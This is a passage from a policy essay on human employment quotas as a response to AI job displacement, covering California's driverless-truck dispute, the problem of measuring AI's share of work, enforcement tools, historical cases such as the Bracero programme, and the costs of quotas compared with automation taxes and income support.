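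The union's public arguments are mostly about danger. Teamsters California (2026) warns of 80,000-pound driverless vehicles and cites rising concern about robotaxis, though it also calls the trucks an existential threat to its members' livelihoods. It cites a poll in which four in five California voters wanted a human safety operator in every self-driving truck and delivery vehicle. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, accuses the union in *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they’re suing to stop it* (2026) of using safety to conceal an argument about jobs. The institute accepts that the procedural complaint may have merit, but points out that the union is asking the court for full repeal when it could ask for the missing study.

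The accusation is partly fair, but supporters can care about both safety and jobs. A truck driver shares the road with these vehicles and also stands to lose a job to them. A better test of a safety argument is what evidence would persuade its supporters to give up the rule. Neither the bills nor the lawsuit specified a crash rate low enough that a human operator would no longer be required.

Testing has begun in the meantime. Popa (2026), in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*, reports that the DMV gave its first permits to Aurora Innovation and Kodiak AI in August, within days of the lawsuit. Kodiak was running a few trucks, mostly around its Mountain View office, with safety drivers at the wheel.

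The politics then shifted in the union's favor. Xavier Becerra, who had promised to reverse the truck rules as governor, won the election in November 2026 (Trageser, 2026, *Xavier Becerra beats Trump-backed Steve Hilton in California governor's race*). He takes office in January 2027. He could act before California has a driverless truck, because only a few trucks are on the road and they have half a million miles to cover before any of them may run without a person on board. Reversing the rules would restore a complete ban, which is stricter than the human operator requirement that the legislature voted for.

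The DMV can act quickly on safety grounds. On 17 November it barred Waymo's robotaxis from the state's freeways after recent incidents, calling them an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). No California agency could have stopped the cars that quickly to protect taxi drivers' jobs.

A permanent operator rule would be expensive. The American Transportation Research Institute, an industry research body, estimates that drivers' pay and benefits make up over 40% of the cost of running a truck. If every truck must carry a person, its owner pays for both the driver and the driving system. Federal limits on working hours would presumably also apply to that person, so the truck could not run through the night. Few companies would buy the system unless it prevented a great many crashes. The 30% quota in the invented industry still lets firms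 save on 70% of the work, whereas requiring one operator per truck removes nearly all the savings. The operator rule would keep more jobs for as long as it lasted, but give truck companies more reason to fight it.

### Washington and the states

Federal law could settle the matter before California does. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes states writing their own rules without national ones. By October the US Department of Transportation was updating its regulations so that automated and human-driven trucks could share the highways, according to *USDOT maps the road ahead for autonomous trucks* (Garner-Bunch, 2026). CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking* describes a bill in Congress, the proposed SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, that would set federal safety standards for autonomous vehicles and speed up their deployment.

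Federal law prevents a state from applying a different standard to an aspect of vehicle performance that a national standard covers, so a national standard can displace state rules without an explicit override. It is less clear whether a requirement for a human operator counts as a standard for vehicle performance, so a court might have to decide.

Since 1994, federal law has barred states from regulating the prices, routes or services of trucking companies, but it leaves them their authority over vehicle safety. The Supreme Court said in 2002 that this exception covers rules that genuinely respond to safety concerns. A state that required a human operator to protect jobs would therefore be inviting a legal challenge, but it would have a defence if its purpose were to prevent crashes. This gives supporters of an employment rule a strong incentive to describe it as a safety rule, whatever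 their main motive. States may also regulate rail safety until the federal government regulates the same subject, so the 2024 crew rule both protects conductors and limits what states can add.

### Which rules lasted

| Rule | Main stated reason | In force | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas full-crew law | Safety | From 1907 | Upheld in court as late as 1968 |
| Firemen on US diesels | Safety | 1937–1972 | Arbitration, then a gradual phase-out |
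| Minimum spending on US radio musicians | Jobs | 1938–1940 | Lapsed |
| British limits on broadcasting records | Jobs | Until shortly after 1988 | Ended after a competition inquiry |
| Indian products for small firms | Jobs | 1967–2015 | Government removed products in stages |
| Indian cloth for handlooms | Jobs | Since 1985 | In force, with a shorter list |
| New Jersey self-service ban | Safety | Since 1949 | In force |
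| Oregon self-service ban | Safety and jobs | Since 1951 | Relaxed in 2018 and 2023 |
| California ban on heavy driverless vehicles | Safety and jobs | About a decade, to 2026 | Lifted, but the next governor may restore it |

Safety rules fared better in American courts because judges were reluctant to second-guess a legislature about danger. That advantage depends on the legal system, since India's courts accepted protecting livelihoods as a sufficient reason. Outside court, rules have also lasted without a strong safety case. India reserved hundreds of products for small firms for decades on openly economic grounds, and New Jersey's ban on self-service gasoline remains in force although most of the evidence for its safety purpose no longer holds.

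How easily people could avoid a rule explains more of the differences in the table than the rule's stated purpose does. Drivers in New Jersey can avoid fuel attendants only by filling up in another state. British radio stations had no other source of records, but listeners could hear them elsewhere once pirate stations began broadcasting from ships. American railways could not avoid the crew rules, but their customers could send freight by road, and Indian shoppers could buy imported toys or power-loom cloth. By this measure, a rule requiring human operators in trucks could last, because deliveries to a Californian warehouse cannot be moved to a country without the rule. Rules for translators or accountants would be easier to avoid because their work can be done abroad.

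Supporters who defend these rules on safety grounds may also lose the argument later. If driverless trucks turn out to crash less often than human drivers, safety becomes a reason to remove the person. Supporters of an openly economic rule would not face that problem, but they would have to defend its cost per job, which the firemen's union and the Teamsters have mostly avoided doing.

A rule can stay in force while the jobs it protects disappear. The handloom reservation is still law, although the number of weavers has roughly halved. For long-serving firemen, how their agreement ended mattered more than whether it lasted, because the phase-out let thousands of them keep their jobs until they retired or chose to leave.

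## What a quota on AI would have to count, and who could check it

An inspector enforcing a full-crew law could count the people on a train. A nationality quota is almost as simple, because it divides one number of people by another. A minimum share of human staff would have to divide the number of people by a total that includes AI, which has no natural headcount. One program can answer a thousand customers at once, and a firm can start or stop copies of it in seconds.

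Some firms include AI in their headcount. In January 2026 the head of the consultancy McKinsey said it had a staff of 60,000, made up of 40,000 people and 20,000 AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. IBTimes UK's *The 50/50 Future* reports that he then corrected the number of agents to closer to 25,000. The correction lowered the human share of McKinsey's staff from 67% to 62%, although the same people were in the same jobs.

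### One call centre, six human shares

A hypothetical call centre has 50 employees who each work 160 hours a month. Each month they answer 48,000 difficult calls, which take ten minutes each, and software answers 192,000 simple calls, which would have taken people five minutes each.

| What the inspector counts | People | AI | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees and software products | 50 | 1 | 98% |
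| Employees and software sessions at the busiest moment | 50 | 150 | 25% |
| Working hours and computing hours | 8,000 | 1,600 | 83% |
| Tokens | 48 million | 960 million | 5% |
| Calls | 48,000 | 192,000 | 20% |
| Hours that people would need for the same calls | 8,000 | 16,000 | 33% |

With a 30% quota, the centre would comply on three of these counts and break the law on the other three.

Tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write, seem a convenient unit because AI companies already bill by them. The table assumes that the software uses 5,000 tokens a call, of which the customer hears 500 and the rest are hidden reasoning. If the inspector left out the hidden tokens, the human share would rise from 5% to 33%. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue for research into taxing tokens but concede that they are not a standard unit, since the count for the same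 sentence varies by model and language. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) objects that a token count "tracks the wrong thing" and that a provider can redefine it.

Computing time is no steadier a measure, because it falls when a model becomes more efficient. Irwin and colleagues give the example of a provider that improves its model so that it needs half as much arithmetic for the same 1,000 tokens. At the call centre, such an update would halve the computing hours and raise the human share from 83% to 91%, even though the same people answered the same calls.

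The last row, which uses the unit of work from the earlier examples, comes closest to measuring displacement. The call centre could estimate this measure from old records, but elsewhere AI often does work that nobody would have paid a person to do. Suppose a law firm's software reads two million emails for a lawsuit in which junior lawyers would have read a sample of 20,000. At a minute per email, the software does 33,000 hours of work, or about 17 full-time jobs for a year. The firm's human share of work would fall sharply, even though the software replaced only 333 hours of anyone's time.

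### Counting only people

Legislators could avoid these problems by measuring only human employment. They could set a minimum for headcount, for human hours per unit of output, or for payroll as a share of value added, which is a firm's sales minus what it buys from other firms. They could also require people in named roles. The table applies these rules to four invented firms, a few years after a 2026 base year.

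| Firm | Staff in 2026 | Staff now | Payroll as share of value added | Human time per unit of output | Role a law could name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call centre | 150 | 50 | 63% | 2 minutes a call, down from 6 | Customer adviser |
| Law firm | 60 | 45 | 50% | No stable unit | Lawyer |
| Lorry fleet | 130 | 70 | 42% | 50 seconds a mile, down from 94 | Driver |
| Software company run on AI agents | None | 2 | 5% | No stable unit | None obvious |

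A floor at 90% of the 2026 headcount is the easiest rule to check. It would require 135 people at the call centre, 54 at the law firm and 117 at the lorry fleet, but nobody at the software company, which did not exist in 2026. It rewards firms that were already short of staff in the base year. It is also harsh on firms that shrink for ordinary reasons, since the lorry fleet would still need 117 people if it lost half its contracts to a rival. An owner could avoid the rule by closing the call centre and opening a new company, or by replacing full-time staff with part-timers if the law counted people rather than hours.

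The payroll ratio does apply to the software company. If the company has $6 million of value added and the minimum is 30%, it must pay $1.8 million in wages. The two founders could meet that by paying themselves $900,000 each, without hiring anyone. A law firm could similarly relabel its partners' income as salary, since partners own the firm and usually take their income as profit.

The ratio also misses much of the displacement it is supposed to detect. In 2026 the call centre paid $7.5 million in wages and made $1.5 million in profit, so payroll was 83% of value added. It then cut two-thirds of its staff, and payroll fell to $2.5 million. Some of the savings paid for AI, which doesn't count as value added, and competition forced it to pass the rest on to customers, so profit stayed at $1.5 million. The ratio was still 63%, more than twice the 30% minimum. It would have fallen much further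 only if the owners had kept the savings.

A legislature could correct for this by adding AI purchases back into the denominator, but someone would then have to decide which purchases count as AI. Faivre and Cen (2026) face the same difficulty with taxes in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*. They ask, for example, whether the electricity behind ordinary search results is AI-related when those results also help produce training data. They also point out that payroll taxes are difficult to extend to software because the "pay" of an AI "worker" is hard to measure. As one remedy, they consider requiring companies to put their AI activities in a separate subsidiary. That might work for a conglomerate, but a law firm whose lawyers all draft with AI has no distinct AI business to move into a subsidiary.

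A quota set in human hours per unit of output suits the call centre and the lorry fleet, whose output an inspector can count. A minimum of three staff minutes per call would require 75 people at the call centre. The firm would get credit for having staff on duty, whether or not they took any calls. It could also comply without hiring, by counting each customer's repeated calls as a single "case". If 240,000 calls became 160,000 cases, its 50 employees would provide exactly three minutes for each. The law firm has no comparable unit, because a simple will and a corporate merger each count as one matter. At the software company, another million users may require no extra work, with or without AI.

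Saudi Arabia's recent employment quotas apply to named roles. Clyde & Co's *The first Saudisation updates of 2026* (2026) describes 60% quotas for Saudis in ten marketing occupations and nine sales roles, which apply only to firms with at least three people in those jobs. *Saudi Arabia tightens rules to boost employment of citizens in finance jobs* (Nagraj, 2026) reports that a finance quota announced in November covers firms with two or more staff in 17 professions. Under the marketing rule, a firm with two Saudis and three foreigners in marketing has to replace one foreigner with a Saudi. If it replaces all three foreigners with software instead, it has two marketing staff and the quota no longer applies.

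A rule against displacement would therefore have to require a person in a specific role, as the proposed operator rules for driverless lorries did. That is feasible for lawyers and drivers, because their licences define the job. "Customer adviser" is only a title, so the call centre could give it to one person who monitors 150 software conversations. The software company has no role that a legislator would think to name.

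### Finding an equivalent of the visa

The Saudi government could enforce Nitaqat because firms needed visas that only the state could issue, and because the state's own records showed which firms were below quota. Firms don't need visas to use software, so a government enforcing a human employment quota would have to withhold something else that firms need, and get its information from records that firms don't control.

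Tax records are the best source for checking a quota. Faivre and Cen argue that a government could introduce an AI tax fairly quickly because firms already file returns and auditors already check them against other records. An inspector could use the same returns to check a headcount floor or a payroll ratio at all four firms. The inspector could not tell from them whether the people on the payroll did any work, because people employed only on paper also pay tax.

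The tax system offers weaker sanctions than the visa system did. Suppose firms below the quota could no longer deduct their spending on AI from taxable profit. If the call centre spends $2 million a year on AI, losing the deduction would cost it $420,000 at the American corporate rate of 21%. Hiring the 85 people it needs to reach its headcount floor, at $50,000 each, would cost $4.25 million. The penalty would have to be about ten times higher to change its decision.

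Public contracts would give a government more leverage over some firms. The Minnesota bill described earlier would use them to punish employers that automate without notice. Losing state work could ruin a call centre that runs a benefits helpline, but the penalty would not affect a software company that sells only to consumers. A large supplier could also bid through a well-staffed subsidiary and automate the rest of its business.

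Licences would give regulators a powerful way to enforce a quota in industries that require them. A law firm cannot practise without licensed lawyers, and a lorry fleet needs permission to operate, so their regulators could make staffing a condition of renewal. Most office work needs no licence. To enforce a quota on call centres this way, a government would first have to create a licence and an agency to issue it.

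Cloud companies, which rent out the computers that run most AI, are the closest equivalent to the visa office because they could cut a firm off. Under the token tax that Irwin and colleagues propose, these companies would keep the records and enforce the tax. They already collect data on how much computing each customer uses and for what kind of workload. They would first compare the tokens an AI provider reports with their own logs. If that failed, the provider would pay a standard rate for its type of model, and as a last resort it would have to open its systems to auditors. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the first two stages are unsolved, so enforcement today would need the intrusive audits. Providers can hide reasoning tokens, split the same text into tokens in several valid ways, or secretly substitute a cheaper model.

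Even perfect logs of the call centre's computing would not show how many advisers it had replaced. Cloud companies would also have a reason not to report customers, because they would lose the business of any they reported. And a firm can avoid cloud companies by running an openly available model on its own machines. Irwin and colleagues suggest closing this gap with an international register of advanced chips, but the register would probably cover big data centres more easily than a few computers in a law firm. Faivre and Cen expect a tax on bought-in AI to encourage firms to develop their own. They add that a low tax might not have this effect on firms that use AI only as a tool, because building it is expensive.

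These records would be more useful together. A company with two employees and a $4 million computing bill would stand out to an inspector who could see both figures, though the inspector would have to visit to learn whether the company had replaced anybody.

Klinova and Bell, in *Shared Prosperity Targets for the AI Industry*, would place the duty on AI companies instead. They want regulators to require these companies to measure and disclose how many jobs their products create and eliminate. They expect the publicity to push companies into setting targets. Regulators would have fewer firms to deal with, but the supplier of a general-purpose model may not know that a customer has closed a department. If a customer uses models from three suppliers, each supplier can also blame the other two for the job losses.

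### Suppliers abroad and firms with no history

A bank that buys its telephone service from the call centre could switch to a foreign supplier with no human staff. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* describes how the value of AI work can leave a country as a licence fee, and suggests taxing that value where customers use the service or withholding tax as the payment crosses the border. The levy would need rules against profit shifting, because an owner can route the fee through a low-tax country. Assessing the tax requires little more than an invoice, but enforcing a quota would also require the government to know how many people worked on the service. The government could make the bank obtain a certificate from the supplier, but its inspectors would have no right to enter the supplier's offices.

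The bank could also hire the two-person software company. If the quota exempted firms with fewer than ten employees, as Nitaqat did at first, an exemption meant for corner shops would also cover the most automated supplier in the market. A legislature could instead base the requirement on sales. At one employee for every $500,000, a software company with sales of $10 million would need 20 people. But some internet companies had very few employees long before AI agents. Craigslist, an American site for classified advertisements, had about 50 staff and estimated sales of $690 million in 2016, so it would have needed nearly 1,400 employees. A legislature could set different ratios for different industries, as Saudi Arabia did, but firms would then have a reason to argue about which industry they were in.

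Trade agreements limit how a government can treat foreign suppliers. Under the World Trade Organization's agreement on services, a country that has fully opened a sector may not cap how many people a supplier employs there. The clause concerns maximums, so a minimum that applied equally to domestic and foreign firms would be easier to defend than a ban on foreign services produced by too few people. In 2005 the organization's appeal judges held that American bans on remote gambling amounted to a quota of zero in a sector the United States had opened. A foreign supplier's government could argue the same about a ban on services produced without human staff.

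A government might also face retaliation even if its rule was legal. Irwin and colleagues recall that the United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed digital services, because most of the companies affected were American. They think a coalition with a large market, such as the European Union, could resist this pressure better than a single country.

### Quotas that reward automation

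Nationality quotas don't count machines, which gives firms a reason to use more of them. The Saudi construction firm from earlier sections could meet its quota by cutting 17 foreign workers. If machines took over their work, the firm would comply without hiring anyone and might build as much as before.

Singapore has used this effect deliberately. *Singapore's productivity challenge* (2016) quotes former minister Tony Tan as saying that the country had "no choice but to speed up the pace of automation and mechanization" if it was to rely less on foreign workers without losing growth. More recently, the government lowered the number of foreigners a builder could employ for each local worker from seven to five. The Ministry of Manpower's *Supporting transformation in the process and construction sectors* presents the cut as a way to make firms more "manpower-lean". A builder with 10 locals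 and 70 foreigners could comply by hiring four more locals or by automating 20 foreigners' jobs, and the ministry evidently hoped for automation.

Saudi Arabia pursues both aims at once. In July 2022 it launched a programme to move 4,000 factories from low-skilled labour to automation, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia announces plan to automate 4,000 factories* (2022). The Saudi Ministry of Industry and Mineral Resources' *Future Factories Program Initiative* lists new jobs for citizens among the programme's aims. The cabinet has since abolished the levy on foreign workers in factories, and Saudi Gazette suggests that factories could put the savings into automation, among other things. However, without the levy, factories save less by replacing a foreign worker with a machine.

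These policies show what governments intended, but there is little evidence of what Gulf firms did. Nobody seems to have compared machinery or software purchases by firms above and below their Nitaqat quotas. Naufal (2025), in *Navigating the AI Revolution*, notes that foreigners hold many, if not most, of the Gulf jobs that AI is likely to affect, but says the available data do not allow a robust quantitative evaluation.

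An estimate from Qatar suggests that automation alone would not raise citizens' share of the workforce. The Near East Policy Forum's *Artificial Labour Markets in the Gulf* cites a Hamad bin Khalifa University report which calculated that AI could replace the equivalent of 670,064 foreigners' jobs and 49,764 Qataris' jobs. Qataris would therefore bear 7% of the losses, though they make up only a little over 5% of workers, based on Cortés and colleagues' figure of almost 95% for foreigners. If AI replaced all these jobs, the citizens' share would fall slightly, presumably because a larger share of them work in offices. It would rise only if employers automated foreigners' jobs first, which a nationality quota gives them a reason to do.

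A doctoral thesis by Aldubayan gives some reason to doubt that Saudi firms could do this easily. It estimates how readily Saudi workers and capital combined can replace foreign workers in two Saudi industries, and finds very little substitution. If that is right, firms that lose foreign workers mostly produce less. But the estimates reflect the equipment those industries had, and software that can hold a conversation may replace a foreign clerk much more readily than a crane replaces a foreign labourer.

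### The tomato harvester

The best evidence that firms mechanise when a government takes away foreign workers comes from American farms. From 1942, the Bracero programme brought Mexican men to the United States for seasonal farm work, nearly half a million a year at its height. The government ended it on 31 December 1964 to raise the pay and employment of American farm workers.

Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, used records from government and presidential archives to measure how far each state had relied on these workers. In 1955, the workers made up more than a fifth of seasonal farm labour in six states, including California and Texas, while other states had a few or none. If the policy worked, pay and employment for Americans should have risen most in the six states that lost the most workers.

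Farm wages did not rise faster in states that had employed Mexican workers. NBER Digest's *The Effects of Excluding Low-Skill Foreign Workers* (2017) reports that between 1964 and 1969, average farm wages rose by roughly 14% in those states, whether they had employed many Mexican workers or few, and by about 21% in states that had employed none. Clemens and colleagues calculated that, under standard economic theory, wages in a state where Mexicans had been 30% of the workforce should have risen by about 12% if farmers changed nothing else, or by 3% if they could only add more of their existing equipment. The data reject both predictions. The number of Americans in seasonal farm work did not noticeably rise either.

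Many farmers mechanised instead. A machine that roughly doubled the tomato harvest per worker had been on sale since the late 1950s, but few Californian growers had bought it. They adopted it very rapidly once the Mexican workers were gone. Adoption did not jump in Ohio, which the change did not affect. Cotton and sugar beet growers also seem to have mechanised faster. No comparable machines existed for crops such as asparagus, strawberries and lettuce. Clemens and colleagues examined six such crops and found large, lasting falls in production for five of them in the affected states.

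Members of Congress from the states that used the programme most kept voting for it, which suggests that farmers did not let it end because machines had already made it unnecessary. Farmers probably did not replace the Mexican workers with unauthorised ones either, since more than 99.5% of those who arrived in 1963 and 1964 went home, and border arrests did not rise much in the following years. Clemens and colleagues call the evidence that machines were the reason suggestive, and it is weaker than the evidence on wages.

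Inventors, like farmers, responded to the loss of labour. *Labor Supply and Directed Technical Change* matches patents to crops and finds that new technology increased sharply for the crops that had lost the most labour, especially for their most labour-intensive tasks. Conversely, Cortés and colleagues cite research by Lewis that found manufacturing plants in areas with many low-skilled immigrants adopted much less machinery for the same output.

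The Bracero exclusion restricted workers, whereas a human employment quota would restrict machines. If the quota covered harvesters, the tomato growers' switch to them would be illegal. Growers could still produce less, as happened with strawberries and lettuce, or switch to something the law did not count. If the quota covered AI but not conventional software, the call centre could replace its conversational system with the recorded menus it used before. This would require no extra staff and would give callers worse service.

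### People who approve what software decides

A firm can meet a quota with real employees and still leave all the decisions to software. Khan notes that researchers have called human checks on AI "procedural theater". She also describes a 2026 Washington State law that requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision to deny a healthcare benefit. How much human work a rule like this creates depends on what counts as a review.

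In 2023 ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported that doctors at the health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer system flagged claims in which the treatment did not match a list of approved diagnoses, and the doctors then signed the denials. Cigna disputed the account. A quota that counted human decisions would have credited the company with more than 300,000, although on ProPublica's figures they took about 100 hours of doctors' time, less than a third of one full-time job over the same period.

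Longer reviews don't guarantee independent judgement. In an experiment published in the journal Radiology in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The least experienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. Even very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 45%.

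Employers have little reason to pay for better checking. Suppose software is right in 98 of 100 cases. A reviewer who approves everything is also right in 98, while one who spends five minutes on each case works more than four hours to find each error. A manager with targets to meet will prefer the faster reviewer. The reviewer may still take the blame when something goes wrong. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

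Some legislators have tried to deal with these pressures. Khan describes a California bill that would give workers in critical infrastructure "unimpeded authority" to override an AI model. An earlier version also prohibited performance targets that might push workers to accept the model's recommendations. Another California bill would protect healthcare workers from liability when an AI system causes harm.

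Inspectors could test whether reviewers are paying attention. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and recording how many the screeners notice. A labour inspector could likewise plant wrong decisions in an insurer's queue. The test would expose a doctor who signs everything, but it only works for jobs where there are errors to catch. The call centre could fill its quota with people who listen to calls that the software handles well, and they would pass any test of attention without doing anything the callers needed.

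## Whether a quota would slow job losses, and at what cost compared with other policies

The case for a human employment quota rests on four premises:

1. AI will displace workers faster than they can adjust.
2. A quota would keep those workers employed.
3. Their work is worth more than the output it adds.
4. No cheaper policy would do as much good.

The case for a quota depends on all four claims. A government that accepted the first three could still choose a wage subsidy if it did as much good for less money.

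### How fast people would lose work

Employment statistics so far don't establish that AI has caused large job losses, but they don't rule out modest ones. Earlier waves of automation eventually created new occupations, which is some reason for calm. Falk and Tsoukalas accept this but point out that displaced workers have typically suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. They also cite research finding that technology has replaced people faster since about the 1980s, and that new kinds of work have not always appeared quickly enough to compensate.

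In *Betting on Humans*, Leicht and Ball (2026) oppose laws that freeze today's jobs in place. They argue that nobody can know yet whether such laws are needed, because the first years of a permanent loss of work would look much like the first years of an ordinary industrial revolution. Supporters of a quota can reply that, for the same reason, a government that waits for proof will act late. It could instead pass a quota in advance that takes effect only if, say, unemployment rises by three percentage points in a year.

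How quickly work disappears depends on what has kept AI from doing it. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy where AI can eventually do every kind of work if it has enough computing power. When scarce computing power is the obstacle, firms automate gradually as it becomes more plentiful, and workers have time to move to other tasks. If the obstacle is that nobody knows how to make software do the work, firms automate as soon as somebody finds out. If software can then do the last of the tasks a group of workers is able to do, their pay drops at once.

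In the hypothetical industry from earlier sections, people cost $40 an hour and AI does the same work for $4. Firms would have bought the AI at $39, so the price of computing can't have kept them from adopting it sooner. The first premise is most plausible in industries like this one, where AI goes in a single step from being unable to do the work to doing it at a tenth of the cost.

Restrepo also concludes that, in the long run, a person can earn no more than the cost of the computing that could replace their work. He writes this limit as A × CEU, where A is the value of a unit of computing and CEU is the amount of computing needed to match the person's most computationally demanding task. For the work in the invented industry, the limit is $4 an hour. Some people would have other skills that are expensive to copy and would move to jobs that use them. The rest would have to choose between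 $4 an hour and no job.

Yet in this model, total wages never fall below their level before AI. Restrepo argues that people could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they did before, so if the market employs them elsewhere, their work there must be worth at least as much. Some groups can still lose heavily while others gain. The argument also assumes that people in the zone could still get land and energy, even though AI companies would be bidding for them too. Even if total wages don't fall, their share of national income falls towards zero, because computing power keeps growing and the amount of human work does not.

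### A permanent quota or one that loosens

A permanent 30% quota does little to slow the first job losses, because firms can cut the human share of work from 100% to 30% at once. To slow the losses, a law would have to set the quota near the current share and lower it each year. The table shows how much of its original human work the invented industry would keep at each step, with AI at $4 and the same demand assumptions as before.

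| Required human share | Human work kept, elasticity 0.5 | Human work kept, elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 70% | 82% | 96% |
| 50% | 67% | 91% |
| 30% | 49% | 81% |
| 10% | 23% | 53% |
| None | 0% | 0% |

Lowering the required share by the same amount each year would leave many of the job losses to the end. When the price elasticity of demand is 1, cutting the quota from 100% to 50% removes only 9% of the original human work, because lower prices bring in more customers, while cutting it from 10% to zero removes 53%. To spread the losses evenly, the quota would have to fall quickly at first and slowly later, reaching about 9% when half the jobs had gone. A headcount floor avoids this problem because it sets the number of jobs directly.

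A permanent share quota would cost far more than it first appears. If humans had to do 30% of the work across the whole economy, every three units of human work would allow at most seven units of AI work. The limited number of people would therefore limit the amount of AI work, however cheap computing became. In Restrepo's model the economy grows by adding computing power, and this quota would cut off that growth. It would also keep wages high, since firms would compete for the workers they needed in order to use more AI. Some supporters may consider high wages a fair exchange for the lost growth. A permanent headcount floor would not limit AI in the same way.

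Research on robot taxes supports a temporary measure. *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) models people who choose an occupation before they start work and cannot change it. Robots replace those who chose routine jobs. The model's best tax on robots is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next and 0.6% in the one after that. It then falls to zero, because everyone who was in a routine job when the policy began has retired. A quota based on the same reasoning would protect people already in a trade and expire as they left, much as the American firemen's agreement eventually did.

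Such a schedule is hard to keep. Rebelo and colleagues point out that at every later date the government would gain by breaking its promise and taxing robots again to help the routine workers of that time. Young people who expected this would have less reason to avoid routine jobs. A quota that a legislature can extend has the same problem, and the workers it protects would presumably lobby to extend it.

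A quota that shrinks as people retire also gives employers no reason to hire anyone new. It would not help workers in their early twenties, who show the clearest warning signs in the employment data so far.

### Whether people would stay employed

Nobody has tested the second premise for AI. The closest thing to a test is *Displacement Is Endogenous*, an October 2026 simulation of 300 people and 25 firms in which AI systems apply for jobs alongside people and firms pick the cheapest applicant who is good enough. When AI costs 70% of the human wage, its arrival leaves about 12 fewer people in work. Making dismissals too expensive to be worthwhile reduces that loss to 5, so in the simulation a law against layoffs would prevent about 60% of it. The rest of the loss remains because AI still gets jobs that people would otherwise have filled.

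A headcount floor would work better in this market because it would also require firms to refill vacant posts with people. A quota requiring a 30% human share would do almost nothing, because AI holds about a third of the jobs at the end of the simulation, which leaves firms as a group with more than twice the required share.

In the simulation, about 28 fewer people have jobs when AI costs as much as a person, more than twice the drop when it costs 70% as much. Firms expand less when AI saves them no money, yet AI still takes many of the openings because it applies for several at once and never stops looking. In such a market, a tax that raised the price of AI to the human wage would increase job losses, unless the government spent the revenue on creating jobs.

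These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not a forecast. In the simulation, wages never change and unemployment is roughly 28% even without AI. AI also never costs less than 70% of the human wage, so the $4 case is far outside the simulated range.

Leicht and Ball argue that a firm that cannot easily dismiss people is less willing to try something new, because it has to keep the staff if the experiment fails. They cite research by the economist Philippe Aghion and others which found that strict protection against dismissal in Europe reduces innovation, the entry of new firms and the movement of workers between industries. This objection is stronger against a headcount floor than against a share quota, because a share quota lets a firm close a division and dismiss everyone in it, provided that people do enough of the remaining work.

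But under Nitaqat, which was also a share quota, firms near their quota hired only about one extra Saudi for every four they were short, and firms below it grew more slowly. The second premise is probably true for some workers and false for many, depending on how easily customers can switch to firms the quota does not cover.

### The cost of keeping one person at work

Suppose the quota makes a firm in the invented industry keep one person in a full-time job of 2,000 hours a year. The person's work costs $80,000 a year, and AI would have done it for $8,000, so the firm's production costs are $72,000 a year higher. For a million such jobs, the added cost would be $72 billion a year.

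The $72,000 is not all wasted, because the worker receives the wage. The loss can be measured by comparing the job with another way of giving the worker the money. The government could let the firm use AI and collect the $72,000 saving as a tax, which would leave the firm's costs the same as under the quota. It could then pay the $72,000 to the former worker. The worker would have $8,000 less than in the quota job but 2,000 more hours of free time, so the quota job in effect pays $4 an hour.

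Anyone who values an hour of free time at more than $4 is better off with the income, unless the work brings other benefits. For someone who values it at $15, those benefits must be worth at least $11 an hour, or $22,000 a year, to justify keeping the job.

The comparison also holds for the whole industry. Under the 30% quota, each unit sells for $14.80, and $12 of that goes to wages. A tax of $10.80 on each unit of AI work would lead to the same price and the same sales with no human work. The government could use the revenue to pay displaced workers 90% of what they would have earned under the quota.

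If the government paid only displaced workers, it would have to decide who counted as displaced, and some people would stop looking for work to stay eligible. A universal basic income avoids both problems by paying everyone. But if AI displaces one adult in twenty, a basic income pays nineteen others for each person who lost a job. Under a quota, the government doesn't have to identify displaced workers because firms choose whom to employ, but they may not choose the people who most need the money.

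Counting the value of retained skills could reverse the comparison. Suppose it costs an extra $7.2 million a year to keep 100 people who could take over if an AI system failed. If they could prevent $1 billion of damage in a failure, keeping them is worth the cost when the yearly chance of failure is above 0.72%. Paying people to practise for part of the year, as military reservists do, would cost less. At 200 hours each, the extra production cost falls from $72,000 a person to $7,200. Whether that is enough practice depends on the skill.

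Training a beginner for three years on work that AI could do adds $216,000 to costs. If the resulting expert does work worth $20,000 a year more than AI's, recovering the money takes almost 11 years. If AI matches the expert before then, the investment loses money. Even when training is worthwhile, firms may underinvest in beginners because a trained employee can leave, which is a reason for some public support.

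People may also value work for its own sake. Leicht and Ball say that polls have long found Americans uninterested in a basic income because they want to work for their living. This argument for jobs in general applies less well to jobs that only a quota would keep. Restrepo writes that work has given people the sense that they would be missed, but an employee kept only because of the law would not be missed, at least not for their output.

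Some of the benefits remain even when software could do the task, including colleagues, a daily routine and customers who like dealing with a person. These may be much of the value of a teacher's job but very little of the value of checking invoices. The third premise therefore supports staffing rules in teaching and care much better than it supports a single percentage for the whole economy.

### Taxing automation

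A tax on automation lets each firm keep people where they are worth the extra money, and it raises revenue. Economists have estimated how high such a tax should be, mostly for industrial robots, and their figures are low.

In Rebelo and colleagues' model, the government can see how much people earn but not what kind of work they can do. If it gives generous support to low earners, some highly paid people will cut their hours to qualify. A robot tax narrows the pay gap between routine workers and everyone else, which gives highly paid people less reason to do this and makes redistribution easier. It also makes production less efficient, and the tax that best balances these effects is 5.1% or less.

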